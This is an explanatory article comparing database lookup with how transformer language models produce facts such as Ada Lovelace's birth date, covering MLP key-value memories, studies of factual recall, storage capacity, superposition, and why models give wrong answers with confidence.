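# Do language models store facts or compute them, and why do they state wrong dates with confidence?

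## How a database and a language model each produce a date

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by repeatedly calculating which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. If someone asks a current model when the mathematician Ada Lovelace was born, it will normally answer 10 December 1815, the date in Bodleian Libraries' *About Ada Lovelace*, and it can do so without searching the web. Training must therefore have left some information about Lovelace in the model, but researchers disagree about what form it takes. On one view, training stores associations between subjects and facts, which the model later looks up. On the other, the model computes each answer from many small contributions spread across it, none of which is the fact by itself. The disagreement bears on whether an engineer can correct one fact without disturbing others, and on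 why models sometimes state a wrong date with no sign of doubt.

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) compared a database query for Dante's birthplace with the unfinished sentence "Dante was born in", which a language model can complete. It found that the language model BERT captured factual relations about as well as a database that an extraction program had built from relevant text. In *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* (2021), Razniewski, Yates and colleagues argued that models could help people maintain databases but should not replace them. Their examples come from OpenAI's GPT-3, which newer models have since surpassed, but the differences they listed between models and databases are mostly differences of design.

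### A date in a database

A relational database keeps its contents in tables, with a row for each thing and a column for each kind of detail. The Women's Print History Project's *Byron, Augusta Ada* (2019) is a real record of this sort. Its ID is 67, the last-name field holds "Byron", the first-name field holds "Augusta Ada", and the date-of-birth field holds 1815-12-10. Suppose this row sits in a table called "person". In SQL, the usual query language for such databases, a request for the date would look like this:

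```
SELECT date_of_birth FROM person
WHERE last_name = 'Byron' AND first_name = 'Augusta Ada';
```

*Querying a Table*, in the manual for the widely used database program PostgreSQL, gives the rule for the second line: the program returns only the rows for which the condition after WHERE is true. Here one row meets the condition, and the output is 1815-12-10 with the count "(1 row)". If nobody has entered the person, no row meets the condition, and the program prints a column heading with nothing under it and the count "(0 rows)".

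Five features of the database matter for the comparison with language models. Every record has an address, so the table's name, the number 67 and the column's name together identify one cell, and an administrator can list every cell. Matching is exact, so a query for the last name "Lovelace" returns nothing when the project has filed Lovelace under Byron. The database can return an explicit "not found" result. An administrator can change one date without changing any other entry. Finally, an entry can carry a traceable source or reference, and this one links to VIAF, a shared international file of authors' names.

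When a query returns "(0 rows)", the table has no such row, but the person may still have existed. Some databases can also record absence as a fact. Razniewski and colleagues give the example of Wikidata, the public database linked to Wikipedia, where an explicit entry records that Alan Turing had no spouse, which is different from having no entry about a spouse.

A database can still store a wrong date. IEEE Computer Society's *Augusta Ada King (Née Byron), Lady Lovelace* wrongly gives her date of birth as 15 December, and if a clerk copied that into the table, every query for her birthday would return the error. But someone who suspected a mistake could find the cell, check where the date came from and fix it.

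### From a prompt to a year

Suppose the input, or prompt, is the unfinished sentence "The mathematician Ada Lovelace was born in the year". Software first splits it into tokens, the units of text the model works with, which come from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, from 2019, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to *Words as Difference Makers* (2026). Meta's Llama 3 70B has about 128,000, according to Serret's *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (2026). A year may take one token or several depending on the model, but this example treats it as one.

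Each token has a number that identifies a row in a large table of vectors (lists of numbers). In Llama 3 70B, each row contains 8,192 numbers. The model's first step is therefore a lookup by exact address, but the row it retrieves is only a general-purpose description of a token such as "year". That description is the same in every sentence and contains no fact about any person.

These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 in GPT-3. Each layer, or block, has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP part, which processes one position at a time. (MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron. The design as a whole goes by the name of transformer.) The running vector at each position is the residual stream, and *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes its update as a plain sum:

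vector after layer ℓ = vector after layer ℓ − 1 + attention output + MLP output

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues developed this description of the model in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The stream at any depth is the starting vector plus everything earlier layers have added. A layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding the negative of that contribution.

The prediction comes from the stream at the last token, "year", whose starting vector contains no information about Lovelace. A model with no layers could only guess each token from the one before it, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Attention adds information from earlier tokens, including the name. It computes a query vector at the last position, and a key vector and a value vector at that position and every earlier one. It scores each key by its similarity to the query, converts the scores into weights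 that add up to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream.

An example in Dive into Deep Learning's *Queries, Keys, and Values* shows how a language model's soft lookup differs from a database search. The example store has two entries, key 2 with value 10 and key 5 with value 20. An exact lookup for 5 returns 20, and an exact lookup for 4 matches nothing. A soft lookup scores every key, for example by minus the squared distance from the query, so a query of 4 gives scores of −4 and −1. The softmax function is usually used to convert the scores to weights, by raising the number e to each score and dividing by the total. The weights here are about 0.05 and 0.95, and the weighted average of the values is about 19.5, which neither entry contains. A query of 100 is far from both keys but still returns 20, because practically all the weight goes to key 5.

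In attention, however, the keys and values come from the prompt, and this prompt contains no date. The date has to come from the weights, the numbers set during training. MLP layers make up more than two thirds of a model's weights (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*). An MLP layer multiplies the vector by one matrix to get a longer vector, shrinks or zeroes the weaker entries, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original length. Many researchers interpret the two matrices as the keys and values of a store of facts. The additive description of the model is exact, but it does not show whether that interpretation is right. Elhage and colleagues worked mainly with tiny models that had no MLP layers, partly because they had made so little progress in understanding those layers.

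After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The table gives invented figures for two versions of the prompt, one about Lovelace and one about a nineteenth-century mathematician who never existed.

| Next token | Ada Lovelace | A made-up mathematician |
|---|---|---|
| 1815 | 0.810 | 0.03 |
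| 1816 | 0.060 | 0.03 |
| 1852 (the year Lovelace died) | 0.030 | 0.04 |
| 1880 | 0.001 | 0.07 |
| "unknown" | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| all other tokens together | 0.098 | 0.82 |

The probabilities in each column always add up to one. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. In the first column, 1815 is 13.5 times as probable as 1816 because its score is 2.6 higher, and if every score in the vocabulary dropped by 10, the probabilities would not change. The probabilities therefore cannot show that all the candidates are poor. The second column is flatter than the first, which gives some information about uncertainty, but it is still a distribution over tokens and has no equivalent of the database's "(0 rows)".

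The software then picks one token, usually by taking the most probable one or by sampling, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes. If 1880 is the largest single entry in the second column, taking the most probable token gives the made-up mathematician a birth year of 1880. Sampling directly from the first column would give Lovelace the wrong year 1816 about six times in a hundred. The software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the whole calculation again for the next one. This process produces a full date piece by piece, as well as the "thinking" that many current models write before their final answer. Details have changed since 2019, but Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, finds that recent models with public weights are structurally very similar to GPT-2.

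"I don't know" is therefore another string of tokens that competes with all the others for probability. *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models* (2023) describes models as always guessing, even about things they never learned. For example, when Razniewski and colleagues gave GPT-3 the words "Alan Turing married", its top continuation was "Sara Lavington", at 21 percent, though Turing never married. Newer models sometimes decline to answer, so "always" is now too strong, but they do so by the same procedure, having learned to give "I don't know" a high probability in some situations.

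### Where the weights come from

Training happens in two stages. In pretraining, the developers run the model on a huge amount of text and, at each token, compare its probabilities with the token that actually follows. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave the right token. If the text reads "1815" and the model gave that a probability of 0.02, the penalty is 3.9; at 0.81 it is 0.2. An automatic procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty. It doesn't create a row for Lovelace or record its sources, and text about other people adjusts the same weights. If the training text includes both the Bodleian's date and the IEEE's, training on each raises the probability of that date. In post-training, the developers tune the pretrained weights further on much smaller sets of material, such as example answers and ratings of the model's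 own attempts, so that it responds to questions helpfully and as intended. The GPT-3 that completed the sentence about Turing had only been pretrained. Developers can most directly make "I don't know" more or less likely during post-training.

### Two meanings of "arithmetically"

It is fair to say that a language model's output step produces an answer from probabilities, but it does not follow that the model stores no knowledge. *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (Padovani and Nissim, 2026), a jigsaw puzzle for teaching the public about AI, makes both claims on a card headed "ChatGPT is not a database". The card says that the answer "just comes from probabilities" and that the knowledge is not stored as such anywhere. People often draw a similar contrast by saying that a language model derives facts arithmetically instead of looking them up. The word "arithmetically" has two meanings, which makes it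 easy to infer the second claim from the first.

In the first meaning, a language model computes every output, using multiplications, additions and a few simple functions such as softmax. This doesn't settle whether it stores facts, because a database program also runs as operations on numbers inside a processor, and it still holds records. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, makes the point about the matrix multiplications inside the model. Suppose the input is (2, 1) and the matrix has rows (3, 0) and (1, 4). One can work column by column, combining both inputs to get each output: 2×3 + 1×1 = 7 and 2×0 + 1×4 = 4. One can also treat each row as a stored item, scale it by its input and add the results: (6, 0) + (1, 4) = (7, 4). The first method looks like working something out and the second like retrieving it, but they are the same calculation. Beckmann suggests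 that the two might be separated in practice by measuring how much of the total weight feeding an output comes from its single largest input. A share near one would point to retrieval. Beckmann proposes this as an experiment and reports no results from it.

In the second meaning, the model works the answer out from other regularities and holds no association for that particular fact. This claim is disputed, though it is certainly possible for some facts. Beckmann and Queloz recount an experiment in which researchers trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where the count returns to zero after 112, so that 55 + 71 makes 13. At first the model memorized its training sums, getting all of them right but doing badly on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100 percent. The researchers examined the weights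 and found that the model had learned to treat each number as an angle on a circle and add the angles. They switched off parts of the network to test the memorized answers and the general method separately, and found that the method had formed before training removed the memorized answers. Both were arithmetic in the first meaning, but only the circle method was also arithmetic in the second.

A birthday is harder to compute than a sum. Other facts can narrow down the year. According to the Bodleian Libraries, Lovelace died on 27 November 1852 at the age of 36. Subtraction gives a birth year of 1816, which is one year too late because Lovelace's thirty-seventh birthday was still 13 days away. No rule leads from the rest of Lovelace's life to 10 December, so a model that reliably produces that day must have learned it from training text that gave the date. The weights could hold the date as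 an association that a researcher can find and edit, somewhat like record 67, or as many small adjustments that also serve other predictions.

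## The view that facts are stored in the weights and looked up

The most general argument for stored facts is that almost everyone's birthday is as arbitrary as Lovelace's, so a model that correctly gives the birthdays of thousands of people must hold some information about each one in its weights.

### How much information a birthday takes

Picking one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits, so a choice between two takes one bit and a choice among eight takes three. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented people whose birthdays could fall on any of 28 days in any of 12 months in any of 200 years, which gives 67,200 possible dates, or about 16 bits per person. Knowing the century halves the number of candidates, which saves only one bit, and even knowing the exact year leaves 336 possible days, or 8.4 bits. Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*,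 makes a similar estimate for the year in which an institution was founded. Background knowledge can narrow the year to about 500 candidates, and the model has to store the remaining 9 bits.

A model that can learn any list of birthdays for 10,000 of these invented people needs a different setting of its weights for each possible list, because two copies with identical weights give identical answers. Distinguishing all the possible lists takes about 160,000 bits. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that, with a fixed number of bits per weight, the number of weights must grow at least in proportion to the number of facts times the logarithm of the number of possible answers. Because the proof covers every kind of model, it shows that the information is somewhere in the weights but not what form it takes.

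The argument is weaker for facts that one can partly guess. In a series of posts on how language models recall facts, Google DeepMind's interpretability team defines pure memorisation as a task in which earlier examples do not help with new ones, except by showing which answers are common. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers does not help one work out which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. Many real tasks are what the team calls memorisation with rules of thumb. One can form most English plurals by adding an "s", but has to memorise "children". Recalling a birth year is somewhat like this, since a person's name, profession and contemporaries all narrow it down. Recalling the day and month is much closer to pure memorisation.

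### The MLP layer as keys and values

The usual candidate for where this information sits is the MLP layer, with its two matrices. The layer's output is a sum with one term for each neuron, meaning each entry of the longer vector in the middle of the layer:

MLP(x) = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + … = Σ f(x·kᵢ)vᵢ

Here x is the vector that arrives from the residual stream. Each neuron has a key k, which comes from the first matrix, and a value v, which comes from the second. The product x·k multiplies matching entries and adds them up, so it is large when the input resembles the key. The simplest version of the function f, called ReLU, replaces every negative score with zero. The result is the neuron's coefficient, which determines how much of its value the layer adds to the stream. Unlike the weights in attention, the coefficients need not add up to one, so a layer can add many values at full strength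 or almost none. (The formula leaves out some constants, and many recent models multiply two scores to get each coefficient.)

Suppose the prompt is about Michael Jordan, and attention has already copied the first name to the position of the surname. The example below uses invented numbers and shows only a few entries of each vector. The first entry of the input x is 1 if the first name is Michael, the second is 1 if the surname is Jordan, and the third is always 1, so here x = (1, 1, 1). The values push towards "basketball", "baseball" and "Middle East", in that order.

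| Neuron | Key | x·k | After ReLU | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, −1) | 1 | 1 | (4, 0, −1) | (4, 0, −1) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (1, 0, 2) | (1, 0, 2) |
| 3 | (1, −2, 0) | −1 | 0 | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Total | | | | | (5, 0, 1) |

"Basketball" has the highest total by a wide margin. Neuron 1 is active only when both names are present, because either name alone gives it a score of 0. In a sentence about the country Jordan, only neuron 2 is active, and the total of (1, 0, 2) favours the Middle East. For "Michael Smith", only neuron 3 is active, and the total of (0, 2, 0) favours baseball, even though the layer stores nothing about any Michael Smith.

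Beckmann argues that the two matrices do different jobs in cases like this. The first combines "Michael" and "Jordan" into a recognition of the person. The second performs what Beckmann calls feature recall, in which the input is only a trigger and the content comes from the weights. In the table, a single number, the 4 in the first value, encodes the fact that Jordan plays basketball. Beckmann adds that such an association can also be false, since it is whatever connection the model formed in training. Beckmann and Queloz give a similar example with a date, in which the input is a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction and the output is 0.9 of "San Francisco", 1.0 of "completed in 1937" and 0.8 of "designed by Joseph Strauss".

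These are idealised cases. Models represent more features than they have neurons, so a feature such as "Golden Gate Bridge" is usually a direction spread over many neurons. A weight matrix can map one such direction to another just as well, so recall still works, but no single weight stores the fact.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, tested the key-value interpretation on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons in each layer. ("Feed-forward layer" is another name for the MLP layer.) They sampled 160 keys, found the 25 passages that activated each key most, and had graduate students look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key. Some patterns were superficial, such as text ending in "substitutes", while others, mostly in the upper layers, concerned meaning, such as text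 ending in a range of times.

The evidence about the values was thinner. In the upper layers, the token that a value favoured most matched the next word of its key's top passage only up to 3.5 percent of the time, though chance would give just 0.0004 percent. A typical input also activated between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top prediction was not the top prediction of any single neuron, so the memory blends its entries. Most of the patterns the students described were general features of text, not facts about particular people.

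The neurons are still fairly good units of analysis. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared them with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that researchers train to split a model's activity into more readable parts. It found that the original keys and values were nearly as easy to interpret.

### From a name to an answer

The best-known account of how a whole model recalls a fact comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-J about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should continue with "Apple". They disabled parts of the calculation to see what changed, and concluded that recall takes three steps.

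First, the early MLP layers enrich the vector at the last token of the subject's name. When the researchers converted this vector into a ranking of tokens, close to half of the top 50 were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. For the American football player Joe Montana, they included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers at that position cut the share of such words by about 88 percent, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30 percent. Attention uses only the current and earlier tokens, so the vector at the name cannot depend on the words after it. The early layers therefore have to add many attributes at once, regardless of which one is needed to complete the sentence.

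Next, attention passes the relation, here "is owned by", to the last position in the prompt. Blocking this path lowered the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45 percent.

Finally, attention at the last position uses the relation to extract the attribute from the enriched subject. In 68.2 percent of GPT-2's prompts, the eventual answer was the top token in at least one attention layer's output. That answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so attention was selecting it and not just copying the top-ranked token.

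On this account, a model given "Ada Lovelace was born in the year" would add 1815 to the vector at "Lovelace", along with much other information about her, and attention would pick out the date at "year". But the experiments included only prompts that the models completed correctly, so they don't show which step fails when a model gives a wrong date.

Later work supports the claim that models store facts in their weights, but not that the facts are always in the MLP layers. Geva and colleagues had already found that, in 30.2 percent of the cases where GPT-2's attention extracted the answer, the weights of an attention head (one unit of an attention layer) linked the subject to that answer. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the analysis on 17 models. GPT and Llama models relied on early MLP layers, as expected, but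 Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen relied more on early attention layers. The researchers confirmed this by completely blocking the output of those attention layers, although corrupting the output had made little difference. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with no MLP layers. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, these models stored as much per weight as ordinary ones.

### Looking for the lookup table

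A team at Google DeepMind tried to work out exactly how a trained model gets from a name to a fact. They studied how Pythia 2.8B, a model with public weights, links athletes to their sports, and isolated five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons in total. Given a two-token name, these layers identified the right sport out of three 86 percent of the time.

Google DeepMind rejected the simplest possibility, that every neuron works like neuron 1 in the table above and maps a pair of names directly to the facts about that person. Interfering with the connections between the five layers hurt performance, so the later layers were building on the earlier ones. If every neuron worked like neuron 1, the same neurons would also matter for every fact about a person. But when the team removed neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan, they found almost no overlap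 between the neurons that mattered for different facts. The only pair of facts with a moderate correlation was the year Jordan entered the NBA draft, 1984, and the year of an Olympics, 1992. The team suspected that this was because both are years, but had no good explanation.

The other hypothesis, "hash and lookup", was that early layers scramble each full name into a code, called a hash, that does not resemble the codes of similar names. Later layers then use the code to look up the sport. This would avoid a problem with looking up facts from a plain sum of a first name and a surname. If a neuron simply adds a score for each name and responds to both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, it must also respond to at least one of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, because the scores for both pairs add up to the same total. The team deliberately stated the hypothesis in a strong form that could be proved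 wrong.

| What strong "hash and lookup" predicted | What the team found |
|---|---|
| The early layers contain no readable information about the sport, and then it appears suddenly | A simple classifier could already read some of it early on; accuracy rose fairly smoothly, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5 |
| The early layers treat known and unknown names alike | Known names produced larger outputs, even in a layer before the five |
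| The early layers break up the similarity between names that share a part | They did so to a large extent, but not completely |

The first two results rule out a hashing stage that ignores who the person is. A looser version, in which hashing and lookup overlap, fits all three results, but the team considered it extremely hard to falsify. They did find one neuron that looked like part of a lookup. It was more active for baseball players, and removing it raised the model's prediction penalty on them from 0.167 to 0.284. But it also responded to the word "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links".

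The Google DeepMind team thought it had mostly failed at its ambitious goal, and it argued in its next post that pure memorisation may not allow much more. One can describe any neuron exactly by listing its output for every input: 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge, and so on. The network's output is then a sum of such tables. If a task has general rules, a better description is often available, such as "this neuron detects vertical edges". A purely arbitrary set of facts has no rules for the intermediate steps to represent, so the list may be the only description. The network then looks facts up only in a weak sense, because the same description fits any network on a finite set of inputs.

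### Fact stores built by hand

Some researchers have calculated weights that store a given list of facts instead of leaving this to training. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) built MLP layers this way in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, and Garcia and colleagues followed with a simpler design. Both groups count a fact as stored if the layer's output for the fact's key scores higher with the right answer than with any other.

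The simpler design builds on the Hebbian memory, a single matrix that is the sum of one product of key and value for each fact. Given a query, it returns the sum of all the stored values, each multiplied by the similarity between its key and the query. Suppose it stores two facts, Lovelace–1815 and Turing–1912, and the two people's keys have a similarity of 0.6. A query with Lovelace's key gives 1815 a score of 1 (the signal) and 1912 a score of 0.6 (cross-talk from the other fact), so the right year has the higher score. If the memory also stores a third person born in 1912, whose key is just as similar to Lovelace's, the score for 1912 rises to 1.2 and the memory returns the wrong year.

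Garcia and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, any MLP layer is exactly equivalent to a memory of this kind with a suitable measure of similarity. Their own layers store a number of facts that grows almost in proportion to the number of weights, which is the best possible rate. These layers also work inside a small transformer, but because attention delivers a slightly noisy query, the right answer must win by a clear margin. Dugan and colleagues had already found that the more facts they packed into a layer, the harder it was for the rest of the transformer to use them.

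This is good evidence that an MLP layer can store facts efficiently, though training may well produce a different arrangement. Even in the hand-built memory, all the facts share one matrix, so no part of it is specific to Lovelace.

### How much the weights can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li used synthetic biographies to measure how much knowledge a model can store. Each invented person had a pronoun and a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, which together came to 47.6 bits, not counting the name. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 10 million such people, then used the probabilities the models gave to the correct details to calculate the minimum information the weights must contain. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models reached 2 bits per weight and none exceeded 2.3. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion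 bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

Real training is less favourable for storing facts. When each fact appeared 100 times, capacity fell to about 1 bit per weight. Making seven-eighths of the training text useless reduced capacity for the useful facts by another factor of 20.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random tokens instead of language. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. A model's probabilities can be used to compress a sequence, with a token of probability p taking up −log₂ p bits. If a trained model gives every token in a sequence a probability of one half, the sequence compresses to 64 bits, and the model has memorised the other 640. The researchers added up the memorised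 bits across all sequences and enlarged the dataset until the total stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per weight. They regard this as a lower bound, since training may not find the best possible weights.

The two figures probably differ in part because the biographies also required the models to learn English sentences, which did not count towards the total. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar test with random labels and got about 0.8 bits per weight. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2.0 for a small set of extra weights added to an existing model. Because results vary with the set-up, it seems safer to rely on the order of magnitude than on any one number.

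Evidence also comes from models that people use. Bojie Li tested 93 models with public weights on factual questions of varying obscurity, and the logarithm of model size accounted for 91 percent of the variation in scores. Newer models scored no higher than older ones of the same size, although they had become much better at reasoning. We would expect this if better methods can compress skills but not arbitrary facts. The benchmark may exaggerate the effect of size, however, because Li dropped questions that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right.

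All of these measurements use a model's answers or probabilities to estimate how much it holds in total. The estimates would be the same whether each fact had its own few weights or every fact was spread across all of them. At 2 bits per weight, a 16-bit birthday uses the capacity of eight weights, but it need not be stored in any particular eight. Allen-Zhu and Li's results on precision are some evidence against a separate record for each fact. Rounding each weight to 8 bits after training barely reduced how much the models held, so they were using 2 of the 8 bits available in each weight, on average. Allen-Zhu and Li infer that the knowledge must be packed very compactly across all the layers, which leaves little room for a separate, labelled entry for each person.

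## The view that facts come out of the same computation as everything else

If a model has no separate, labelled entry for each person, it may be a mistake to treat facts as a special case. A model chooses verb endings, commas and birth years by the same running sum. On this view, the model produces the right date because many of its parts each make some answers a little more likely, and that date gets the most support overall. The information must still be in the weights, but no single part has to hold the date.

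### Adding up weak evidence

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) give a detailed version of this account in *Summing Up The Facts*. They studied 106 prompts, such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia 2.8B, the model that Google DeepMind used for its work on athletes. Because the residual stream is a sum, they could convert each attention head's output into its own set of scores for every token. They also worked out how much of each score came from the subject ("The Colosseum") and how much from the relation ("is in the country of").

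They found four kinds of contribution. Subject heads raise the scores of things associated with the subject, almost regardless of the question. One of them raises the score of "basketball" even when the question is which country Michael Jordan is from. Relation heads raise the scores of many countries, largely the same ones for every subject. Mixed heads use both the subject and the relation. The MLP layers at the last position raise the scores of countries in general. The invented scores below show how these contributions can together produce an answer that none of them gives alone.

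| Source | Italy | Albania | Rome | Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Mixed heads | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| MLP layers | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The subject heads alone would give Rome, and the relation heads alone would give Albania. The mixed heads alone would tie Italy with Rome, and the MLP layers alone would tie it with the other countries. Italy has the highest total because only it gets support from all four sources. If these were the only candidates, softmax would give Italy 83 percent and Albania 11 percent. Without the subject heads, Albania's total would be 7 and Italy's would be 6.

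The real model ranked Italy first, Albania second and Rome third, with Egypt 14th. Albania's high rank makes sense if part of the model raises the scores of countries whatever the subject, but it would be odd if the model had simply retrieved the Colosseum's country.

Chughtai and colleagues call a calculation additive when several components each raise the right answer's score, they favour different other answers, and their sum gives the right answer even where no single component would. Their simplest example is deciding whether a number is divisible by 6. A model could memorise the multiples of 6, or one part could add 1 for even numbers and another could add 1 for multiples of 3, with a fixed 1.5 subtracted. The number 12 then gets a positive score, 0.5, while 8 and 9 each get −0.5. The researchers suspect that combining several simple mechanisms is easier for models to learn than one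 long chain of steps. Giving some support to wrong answers also does little harm, because softmax turns a moderate lead in score into a large lead in probability.

None of the prompts asked for a date, and the researchers did not measure how much each mechanism mattered. The results are better evidence of how the model produces an answer than of where it stored the information. The subject heads read a vector that earlier layers have filled with facts about the Colosseum, much as in the three-step account by Geva and colleagues. Chughtai and colleagues describe facts as stored in one-way lookup tables. Their account therefore keeps the storage at the beginning of recall but replaces the neat selection at the end.

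If dates work the same way, Lovelace's name would add support for 1815 and 1852, and "was born in the year" would add support for years in general. For the made-up mathematician, only the support for years in general would remain.

### Recall, heuristics and guesswork

A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have learned where Lindgren was born, or it may only associate Swedish-sounding names with Sweden. The answer is correct in both cases, so checking its accuracy cannot distinguish them. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) introduces PrISM, a collection of test prompts designed to tell them apart.

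They counted an answer as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five rewordings of the question. They then looked for shortcuts. For example, they asked the model where a person's name was common, and replaced the name with "he" or "she" to see whether the wording alone suggested the same answer. For exact recall, they required a confident and correct answer about a fairly well-known subject, with no sign of a shortcut. To be sure that some answers were not recall, they also asked about people who do not exist. These are some of their examples from GPT-2 XL:

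| Prompt | Answer | Rewordings with that answer | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Ong is a citizen of | Singapore | 7 | Exact recall |
| Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of (invented person) | Ukraine | 6 | Heuristic based on the name |
| Balo Windhair has a citizenship of (invented person) | Canada | 5 | Heuristic based on the wording |
| Joseph Clay was originally from | Ohio (the right answer is Philadelphia) | 1 | Guesswork |

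Saynova and colleagues also checked CounterFact, the dataset Geva and colleagues had used to study recall. Of the 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, they identified 510, or 42 percent, as likely to rely on heuristics. The prompt's wording gave away the answer in 335 cases, the subject's name in 155, and both in 20. Only about 478 prompts had no detected shortcut and a subject popular enough that the model had probably memorised the fact. The filters can show that a shortcut was available but not that the model used it, and they miss some shortcuts.

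These categories also look different inside the model. Causal tracing, a common method for locating facts, scrambles the subject's name and then restores one internal vector at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. For exact recall, the middle MLP layers at the end of the name mattered most, which supports the storage view. For heuristics, no single position was decisive. For guesswork, the late layers at the end of the prompt mattered most. When the researchers averaged over a mix of all three, the result still looked like exact recall, even though only a third of the prompts were of that kind. Earlier studies that averaged over correct answers could therefore have missed the other processes.

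The same model can therefore retrieve one fact and infer another from weak clues. It can get a birth year either way, but it can't infer the day and month from such clues.

### Several routes to the same fact

Even when a model recalls a fact, it may not do so in one place. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For each model, they used 2,000 CounterFact prompts that it had answered correctly, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" (German).

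The researchers first froze the vectors at Merkel's name after a given layer, copying them unchanged into every later layer. They looked for the earliest layer at which they could do this and the model would still answer "German". On average, this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen.

They then tested which of the earlier layers the model could do without. They passed the Merkel vectors directly from one layer to a later one, and filled the layers in between with vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" and not "English", it had not needed the skipped layers. In the Merkel example, the search jumped from the initial token vectors to layer 4, then to layer 8. Repeating this gave a minimal path, a set of layers that is enough to produce the answer but fails if any one is missing.

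| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps in the main path, including the initial vectors | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different path that also works | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average steps in that other path | 9.5 | 10.5 |

Most facts needed several layers. Most of Qwen's main paths were "non-contiguous", the word used in the paper's title, but only a third of Llama's were. The alternative paths were longer and ended much deeper in the model. For about a third of the prompts, the researchers could make a new working path by joining the start of one path to the end of the other.

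Hochman and colleagues did not search every combination of layers, so there may be many more paths. They found the alternative paths only by interfering with the model, and cannot say whether it uses them in normal operation or whether they are left over from training. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that each fact sits in one MLP layer, from which attention retrieves it. They don't show that the model works facts out from other facts, because it could instead store the same fact in several places. Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store knowledge across many layers.

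### Many features in the same neurons

Facts may also overlap within a single layer, since a model has more features than neurons and the features have to share them, which researchers call superposition. An example adapted from *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) represents three colours with two neurons. Red is (1, 0), blue is (−0.5, 0.87) and green is (−0.5, −0.87), three arrows at equal angles. To check for a colour, one multiplies the current vector by that colour's arrow, entry by entry, adds the results, and treats anything below zero as absent.

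| Colours present | Combined vector | Red score | Blue score | Green score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Red and blue | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Red alone comes back correctly. Red and blue together are weaker but still recognisable. All three together cancel out, leaving the same vector as no colour. The first neuron takes part in all three colours, so its value alone does not identify any of them.

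Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once, and most text involves only a tiny fraction of those a model can represent. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that, when few features are active, the number a layer can represent and make accessible can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the main difficulty is reading one feature back despite interference from the others. Beckmann and Queloz add that models can reduce this interference by overlapping features that rarely occur together.

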